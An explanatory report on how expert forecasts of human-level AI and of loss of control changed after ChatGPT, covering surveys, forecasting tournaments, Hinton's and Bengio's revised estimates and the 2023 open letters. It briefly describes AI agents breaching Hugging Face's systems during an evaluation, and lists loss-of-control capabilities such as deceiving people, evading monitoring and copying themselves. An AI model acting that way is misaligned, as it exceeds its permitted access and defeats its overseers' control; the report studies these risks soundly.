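# How Expert Opinion on the Timing of AI Loss of Control Shifted After ChatGPT, 2022–2025

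## What experts expected before ChatGPT

Researchers disagree about when, if ever, AI could become capable enough for people to lose control of it. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Over the next three years, many researchers and forecasters revised their estimates of how soon very capable AI would arrive. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the best known of the few who did so very publicly. The shift is hard to measure because, before ChatGPT, hardly anyone had asked a large group of experts when people might lose control of AI.

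### Loss of control and its stand-ins

More than 100 independent experts worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for policymakers published in February 2026. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. This excludes a chatbot that gives bad advice or a program that misbehaves until somebody switches it off.

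The experts argue that loss of control requires an AI system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the chance. The system would have to carry out long plans on its own despite obstacles, deceive people about what it is doing, infer their beliefs and intentions, and notice facts about its own situation, such as that it is being tested. It would also need to evade monitoring, persuade people and copy itself onto other machines. There is no agreement on how much of each capability it would need, or in what combination. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the experts thought that existing systems showed crude versions of some of these abilities in the laboratory but could not combine them over long periods in the real world. They found that views on the likelihood of loss of control range from considering it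 implausible to taking human extinction seriously as an outcome, and they call its timing "unusually ambiguous".

Survey designers have mostly avoided the ambiguity by asking about human-level AI instead. The best-known series of surveys, which has involved the research group AI Impacts, uses two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Other forecasters prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but they all define it differently, so an AGI date means little without its definition. Results usually come as a median date, the year by which a person,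 or a group's combined forecast, gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. Someone with a median date of 2060 may still consider 2030 a real possibility.

Human-level AI is an imperfect proxy for loss of control, which could come before or after it. It could come before because none of the capabilities listed requires a machine to beat people at everything. A system that was very bad at surgery could still be very good at hiding its actions and copying itself. AI agents well short of HLMI gave some idea of how this might look in the summer of 2026, when they breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members were appointed by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a goal at odds with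 human intentions, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present at once in a real system. People stopped the incident, so it was not loss of control in the full sense, and the panel did not predict a severe case.

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers people passively ceding control, people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, and AI systems gradually accumulating economic, cultural and governmental influence. Any of these could happen before HLMI.

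HLMI might also arrive without any loss of control. Sceptics argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, or that AI will never develop the abilities that loss of control would require. The question is still open. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, found only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, though it recommended continued monitoring of the abilities that could enable them. People who expect loss of control might also date it well after HLMI, if they think it requires AI far beyond the human level. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. An HLMI date is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the date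 of loss of control.

### The surveys up to 2022

That 2022 survey is the usual baseline for opinion before ChatGPT. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Between 12 June and 3 August, 738 of them (17%) replied. Each respondent who got the timing questions gave three years, each paired with a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average crossed 50%.

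For HLMI, that year was 2060, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which compares this survey with the larger one from 2023. AI Impacts had first published the figure as 2059. The forecast assumed that science would continue without major disruption. It was also very spread out, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029.

The expected date had moved little since 2016. That year, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues put nearly the same questions to 352 researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 50% date for HLMI was 2061. Six years later, it was only one year earlier. AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, but most of that drop was due to the six years that had passed between the surveys.

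The FAOL answers are a reason not to put too much trust in any of these years. In 2022 the 50% date for FAOL was 2164, more than a century after the date for HLMI and later than the 2016 figure of 2136. The gap is very odd, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people ought to be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising and could not say what caused it. The order of the questions may be one cause. People who got the FAOL version first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may well make full automation seem distant.

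Smaller changes of wording also affected the forecasts. Some respondents were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year. These questions are logically the same, yet respondents given fixed years made later forecasts in both 2016 and 2022. In 2016, forecasts also varied more with geography than with seniority or citations. Respondents with a first degree from Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those with one from North America put it 74 years away. An average of such varied forecasts is a reasonable summary of what the field said, but it isn't evidence of a consensus.

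Definitions account for some of the spread between surveys. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined high-level machine intelligence as able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and got a 50% date of around 2040 to 2050, much sooner than the 2061 date from Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues used a more demanding definition and noted that, other things being equal, surveys with the easier one should produce earlier dates.

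In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues reported a late-2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every or almost every human task by 2060. They also resurveyed a small panel from the 2016 survey. The panel's combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. These results do not suggest that machine-learning researchers as a group were moving their forecasts earlier before ChatGPT.

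The 2022 survey asked about loss of control, but not when it might happen. AI Impacts asked 162 respondents how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 10%. A separate group of 149 considered the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%. The broader event cannot be less likely than the narrower one, so either the difference is noise between two small random groups or the vivid description of losing control raised the estimates, as AI Impacts acknowledged. The answers measure worry rather than timing, since a researcher who answered 10% could have expected HLMI in either 2035 or 2120.

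### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A second baseline comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which involved far fewer people and much more discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts in the risks under discussion, which included AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on world events, who were usually not AI specialists. Participants worked through four stages, partly in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

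One question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. That is a strange way to define a technology. It does at least settle who decides, but participants had to forecast one man's judgement along with the state of the art. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported these median answers:

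| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The domain experts thought AGI by 2050 was more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did. Only five experts answered this question, so one different answer could have shifted their median noticeably, but a second question showed the same split. It asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which judges try hard to identify the machine), answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among nine domain experts.

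In a follow-up questionnaire between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070. They now defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation of the world. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave 13%. That is lower than the 20.5% the smaller group had given for Bostrom saying that AGI existed, even though the new deadline was twenty years later. Participants this time had no incentive to be accurate and no team to argue with, which may explain some of the difference, but the stricter definition probably explains more.

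In the teams' written arguments, participants who expected AGI early pointed to the language and image models of the previous year or two, and to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that existing methods need only more computing power and data to reach AGI. Their opponents replied that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years and that a fundamental breakthrough was still missing. One team also noted that other forecasters were already shortening their timelines. The AGI forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website that defines AGI by a list of tests, had moved 15 years earlier in recent months. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had built a widely read model of AI timelines, had moved her median for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution from 2050 to 2040 since 2020. Some of the people who followed the subject most closely therefore expected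 advanced AI sooner even before ChatGPT existed, while the surveys of machine-learning researchers had barely changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports the probabilities they had given to four AI outcomes. Three were the scores that language models reached on standard tests. Superforecasters had given these scores probabilities of 9.3% on MATH (competition problems), 7.2% on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 20.1% on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts), while domain experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The biggest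 surprise was the gold-medal-level performance of AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. Across the four outcomes, superforecasters averaged 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%.

The AI results give some support to the experts' AGI dates over the superforecasters', but the four outcomes are not independent tests because they all depend on the same run of progress in language models. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, though the superforecasters came closer. That would fit a general habit among superforecasters of expecting less change, which would make their forecasts worse on AI but better on climate technology. Individual forecasters in both groups also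 failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

The check was even less help in judging whether the worried or the unworried were right about the danger, because the Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The AGI forecasts can first be checked in 2030, for which superforecasters gave a probability of 1% and domain experts 9%.

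## Hinton, Bengio and the two open letters of 2023

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT, and shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yann LeCun. In the months after ChatGPT's release, Bengio and Hinton decided that human-level AI was much closer than they had thought, and began warning publicly that people might lose control of it. LeCun, who had much the same expertise, was not persuaded. Two open letters from the same months attracted more attention than any survey had, but neither contained a forecast.

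### Bengio changes his estimate

Bengio had known the argument about loss of control for years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman machines. He accepted the reasoning but carried on with his work, largely because he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away".

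When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found cases where it produced incoherent output, which suggested that it was still poor at the slow, deliberate reasoning psychologists call system 2 thinking. Within a month or two he was more impressed, because the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. Bengio saw clear progress in deliberate reasoning, and thought OpenAI had probably used the same basic design with more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He had also been working for over two years on a training method that he thought might close the rest of the gap. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

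That is a claim about timing, though a rough one. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, gives the same range of 5 to 20 years, but as a 95% interval and for superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. It gives his earlier estimate as 20 to 100 years. The two versions are not quite consistent, but he may have seen little difference between the milestones, since he believed that a digital system built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically be superhuman. The shift is large in either version, and the exact confidence level probably doesn't mean much.

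The FAQ also has a formula that shows how a date enters into an estimate of danger. Bengio asks for four probabilities:

- P<sub>A</sub>: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford.
- P<sub>B</sub>: given that, somebody will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- P<sub>C</sub>: given that, somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
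- P<sub>D</sub>: existing defences will prevent a catastrophe anyway.

The risk is then roughly P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>)(1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>), where the square bracket is the chance that at least one of the two bad instructions happens. If all four probabilities are 50%, the risk is about 19%. If the defences instead have a 90% chance of working, the risk is less than 4%, so two people with identical timelines can differ fivefold in their estimates of the danger.

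### Hinton and the digital copies

Hinton was still working at Google when he spoke to CBS News in March 2023. According to Futurism, he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. He left Google around the start of May so that he could speak freely about the risks. The German broadcaster DW reported that by then he was telling the *New York Times* he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". The lower ends of these two earlier estimates differ by ten years, perhaps because general-purpose AI and AI smarter than people are slightly different milestones. Like Bengio's, both estimates are recollections, which may make his change of mind look neater than it was.

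Hinton's new estimate was 5 to 20 years. In the same interview, republished by Technology Times, he said he would not rule out a year or two, or even 100 years. With possibilities that far apart, the estimate is closer to an admission of ignorance than to a forecast. But he was no longer confident that there was plenty of time. According to Fortune (2023), he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views and that AI was now very close to human intelligence.

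Bengio had responded mostly to what the new models could do, while Hinton gave more importance to a difference between computers and brains. A neural network's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and any number of computers can run exact copies of them. Each copy can learn from different data, and the copies can then combine the changes to their weights so that they all have what any one of them learned. People cannot do this because no two brains are wired alike, so they have to pass on knowledge slowly through language. Bengio, who adopted the argument, puts speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years.

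Hinton had a second reason to think digital learning might be better. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he pointed out that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot held far more knowledge than any person. He concluded that it probably had a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections. But chatbots are also trained on far more text than any person could read, so their knowledge might come from more data and not from better learning.

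LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more basic objection in 2023, including in a public debate against Bengio that June. He argued that language models learn from text, which leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He thought such models could not really plan, and that reaching human level would take new kinds of systems, not bigger models. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers could design machines to have safe objectives.

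Hinton's argument about copies does not resolve the first objection. If text leaves out something essential, every copy trained on text will lack it, and pooling their weights will not help. His argument supports a conditional claim, that a digital system could overtake people quickly if it ever learns the right things as well as a person does. That is a good reason to expect little time between human-level and superhuman AI, but a much weaker reason to expect human-level AI by 2043. Bengio's reply in the FAQ bears more directly on the date. He agrees that fundamental pieces are missing, but points out that several very well-funded groups are working on them, and asks what happens if they succeed in a few years.

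Later progress has supported Hinton and Bengio on reasoning. By April 2025, Hinton could point to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to agents that act in the world. The gold-medal-level results at the Mathematical Olympiad that July are also hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot reason through a new problem. They are weaker evidence about learning from the physical world, the other half of LeCun's case. His point about the desire to dominate concerns danger and does not address timing. LeCun never held that human-level AI was impossible, and he later gave rough dates of his own.

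### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, issued the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop voluntarily. The proposal was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop other AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

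One of the letter's four questions is "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Another is about nonhuman minds that might "eventually" outnumber and replace people. The letter gives no more specific timing for either. It does say that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and its demand for an immediate pause implies urgency. But six months was only the length of the pause, and someone who expected human-level AI in 2060 could have signed without contradiction.

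For a 2023 course paper, *Why They're Worried*, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, plus nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 signatories in person, and others filled in one of two questionnaires. The results are weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, all of them had already chosen to sign, and MIT was overrepresented.

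Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, or to get regulators' attention. Participants worried mostly about present or near-future problems, including misinformation, lost jobs, fraud, and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was among the few whose main concern was human extinction.

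Struckman and Kupiec do not report how many people signed because they thought human-level AI was near. The closest question in their questionnaires used a five-point scale to measure agreement that AGI is likely "within a lifetime", which someone expecting it in 2030 and someone expecting it in 2080 could both endorse. The interviews suggest that people could sign without expecting human-level AI soon. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, thought current AI was nowhere near human cognition but could already be good enough to do many jobs. A large sample of researchers did not give dates until a survey that October.

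### The Statement on AI Risk

The second letter appeared on 30 May and was one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It includes no deadline, probability or policy proposal. It also doesn't mention loss of control, so people could sign it whether they feared the AI itself or terrorists using AI to make a virus.

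The second letter's brevity brought in people who had not signed the pause letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the first letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023), but he signed the second. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran two of OpenAI's main competitors, signed it too. Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, was first on the list. Bengio signed both letters, and his institute, Mila, confirmed his signature on the pause letter in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

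| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed |
| Sam Altman | Did not sign | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Yann LeCun | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The number of signatures is less informative. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 on the pause letter within two months, while the Future of Life Institute's own page later showed 31,810. The Center for AI Safety said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that it had confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact.

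Critics said both letters distracted people from harm AI was already doing and advertised the technology by exaggerating its power. Some of the sharpest criticism of the first letter came from researchers whose work it cited. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes one of them, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who objected that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make existing dangers worse. The article also notes that the Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

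Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that governments and companies had to address misuse and misinformation now, as well as the risk of extinction. Bengio similarly argued for one set of rules to cover all these harms. The signatory study gives some support to that reply, since many signatories of the pause letter shared the critics' priorities. The charge of hype is harder to dismiss for company leaders, who benefit if investors think their products will soon be enormously powerful. It fits Hinton less well, because he gave up a job at Google to speak. Bengio thought his own interests had made him reluctant to accept the risk, since it was painful to think that his life's work might be dangerous.

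### Dates and hopes after 2023

In October 2023 Hinton told CBS that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in early 2024, he gave a 50% chance that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years, according to Analytics India Magazine. On CBS in April 2025, according to PPC Land, he estimated that superintelligent AI would arrive in 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 years or less. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported his prediction that AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade and might approach Einstein's level within about 20 years.

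The table converts his main estimates into calendar years.

| Date of estimate | Milestone | Estimate | Calendar years | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | By 2043 | Futurism |
| May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years | 2028–2043 | Technology Times |
| Early 2024 | AI smarter than people | 50% within 20 years | 50% by 2044 | Analytics India Magazine |
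| April 2025 | Superintelligent AI | 4 to 19 years, good chance of 10 or less | 2029–2044, good chance by 2035 | PPC Land |
| May 2026 | AI near Einstein's level | About 20 years | By about 2046 | Lichtenberg |

After the jump in spring 2023, the outer limits of Hinton's estimate hardly moved. The 2025 range of 4 to 19 years starts and ends a year later on the calendar than the May 2023 range, although PPC Land called it a significant acceleration. The 2025 estimate did add a good chance of 10 years or less. The Romanes figure may even have moved the estimate slightly later, since it left a 50% chance that AI would still not be smarter than people in 2044. The milestones are also less firm than they look, since Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* describes the same CBS interview as a prediction about AGI, not superintelligence.

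Hinton's record as a forecaster is not especially good either. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His dates are useful evidence that a leading expert changed his mind, but poor evidence of when the milestone will arrive.

In the autumn of 2026, Hinton's public statements became more urgent, but most of his new numbers were not arrival dates. He suggested that governments might have only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety testing, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He also told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction from AI within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate, according to Benčić's *Čuveni nobelovac* (2026). In November, the headline of Sanganee's *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (2026) presented him as warning that AI would kill everyone in three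 years. That claim is very hard to reconcile with the 10% estimate from a month earlier, so the headline is not a sound basis for a new timeline.

Hinton later found a possible way to keep people safe from AI, but he did not move his predicted dates further away. In October 2023 he could not see a path that guaranteed safety. In April 2025 he put the chance of AI taking control from people at 10 to 20%, which he called "just a wild guess". That August he proposed that companies try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would want to protect people even after surpassing them. By mid-2026 he thought it was still possible to make AI that cares about people, but that hardly anyone was putting much effort into it.

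Bengio wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Two years later he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI with no goals of its own, which suggests he thought the problem could be solved. He and Hinton both remained worried. They were among the people interviewed for an *MIT Technology Review* package on correcting AI hype, and Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a note by the journalist who spoke to them, describes the interviews as explaining why.

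## How far the wider field moved

Other researchers joined Hinton and Bengio in bringing their dates forward in 2023. The best evidence on ordinary researchers is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which repeated nearly all of the 2022 questions about fourteen months later. The date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier on one definition and 48 years earlier on another. These results are good evidence that opinion moved, but much weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because the wording of the questions affected the answers even more than that year's events did.

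### The October 2023 survey

AI Impacts wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) took the survey between 5 and 24 October. AI Impacts offered participants $50 each and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people who were especially worried about AI.

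As before, half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half probabilities for fixed years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI). As in 2022, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and gave the two wordings equal weight in the average. They had 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

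| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 10% date for HLMI moved by only two years in 2023, but it was already just seven years away, so it could not have moved much earlier. Both 10% dates were still slightly later than in 2016.

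The shift is far too large to be explained by AI Impacts surveying a wider group of researchers in 2023. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and researchers at the four venues added in 2023 might have had shorter timelines all along. To check this, Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences with those who had not. The two groups' 50% dates differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for FAOL. Random variation is also unlikely to explain the HLMI result (p = .0001 among people who got the fixed-probabilities wording).

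Bias from the 85% who did not reply is harder to rule out. Grace and colleagues checked public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents. Highly cited researchers were also less likely to take part, although citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But the 2022 survey had a similar response rate and presumably similar biases, so non-response casts more doubt on the 2047 date than on the 13-year change.

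The survey cannot show how many people changed their minds, because it compares two groups rather than following the same people. It also cannot show why opinion moved, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both open letters came out between the two rounds.

### The effect of wording

Forecasts put HLMI 34 years away (about 2057) with the fixed-years wording and 17 years away (about 2040) with the fixed-probabilities wording. The headline date of 2047 combines these two quite different answers, and Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives better forecasts. Even the 34-year forecast is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the shift towards earlier dates does not depend on the choice of wording.

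The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger, at 69 years. After testing the questions on researchers, Grace and colleagues suspected that some people think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility. The survey's forecasts for fully automating surgeons and AI researchers were also later than its forecast for HLMI, which makes little sense if HLMI covers every task. Even so, the forecast for AI researchers moved about 25 years earlier in one year, according to AI Impacts.

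Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, gave them equal weight, and used the median probability for each year instead of the average. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely. A quarter gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

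Adamczewski wanted a combined figure partly because readers were choosing between the HLMI and FAOL dates. He looked at 20 papers that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of these dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both it and the much later FAOL date. His combined date may describe neither milestone if respondents understood the two differently. But he is right that the HLMI date of 2047 on its own makes the field look more decided than it was.

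Two comparisons make the HLMI date look more plausible than the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years to human level, compared with 24 years in the HLMI forecast and 93 in the FAOL forecast. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a median date of 2043 for AGI in 2023. Neither comparison shows that the HLMI date of 2047 is correct, because AI can reach human level in one area long before machines can do everything, and the forecasters and researchers were watching the same progress, so their estimates were not fully independent.

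### Single tasks and later events

The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that handles payments. AI Impacts had asked about 32 of them in 2022, and the 50% dates for those tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Twenty-one moved earlier and 11 later. These dates had less room to move than the forecast that shifted by 13 years, because respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years.

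Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 survey, respondents now expected 15 later than the 2016 respondents had. Some of this may come from the method. The gamma distribution starts at the date of the survey, so it cannot put a milestone in the past, and a task that machines can already do gets a new future date every time the survey runs. One of the tasks was to write short, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. Respondents expected this task soonest, but they still put it in the future, even though ChatGPT had been writing quicksort on request for almost a year.

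In 2023, respondents expected milestones in mathematics to take much longer. They thought AI would need 22 years to routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median date for solving such a problem was then about 2054, later than the 2023 forecast despite another year of progress.

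In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey's milestone requires the AI to work without further human input, so it is debatable whether a particular proof meets it exactly, but a forecast of the 2050s was still far too late.

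Taking the same 24 years off the HLMI date would be a mistake, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, while HLMI also requires machines that can wire a house or operate on a patient. But the miss shows that a large group of experts can be badly wrong about their own field, and on this question they expected too little of AI.

### Extinction and failure to control AI

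Unlike Hinton and Bengio, researchers in the wider field did not become more worried as their timelines shortened. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of HLMI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The average probability given to extremely good outcomes also fell slightly.

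Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts had asked two of them in 2022, and their medians were still 5% for AI advances of any kind and 10% for human inability to control AI. The third, new question covered AI advances within the next 100 years, and its median was 5%. The other two had no deadline, and 100 years is too long a period to learn much about timing from the answers.

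The survey question closest to a dated forecast about control asked what some leading AI systems would be like in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one of 11 traits that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Even this is not a forecast of loss of control, since a system could seek power and fail to get it.

Critics have suggested that worried researchers were more likely to take the survey, which would inflate these numbers. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer to the charge that committed activists produced the result, but it doesn't show that the 5% estimate is accurate.

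### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the same people answer each time, so LEAP can track when individuals change their minds, which the AI Impacts surveys cannot do.

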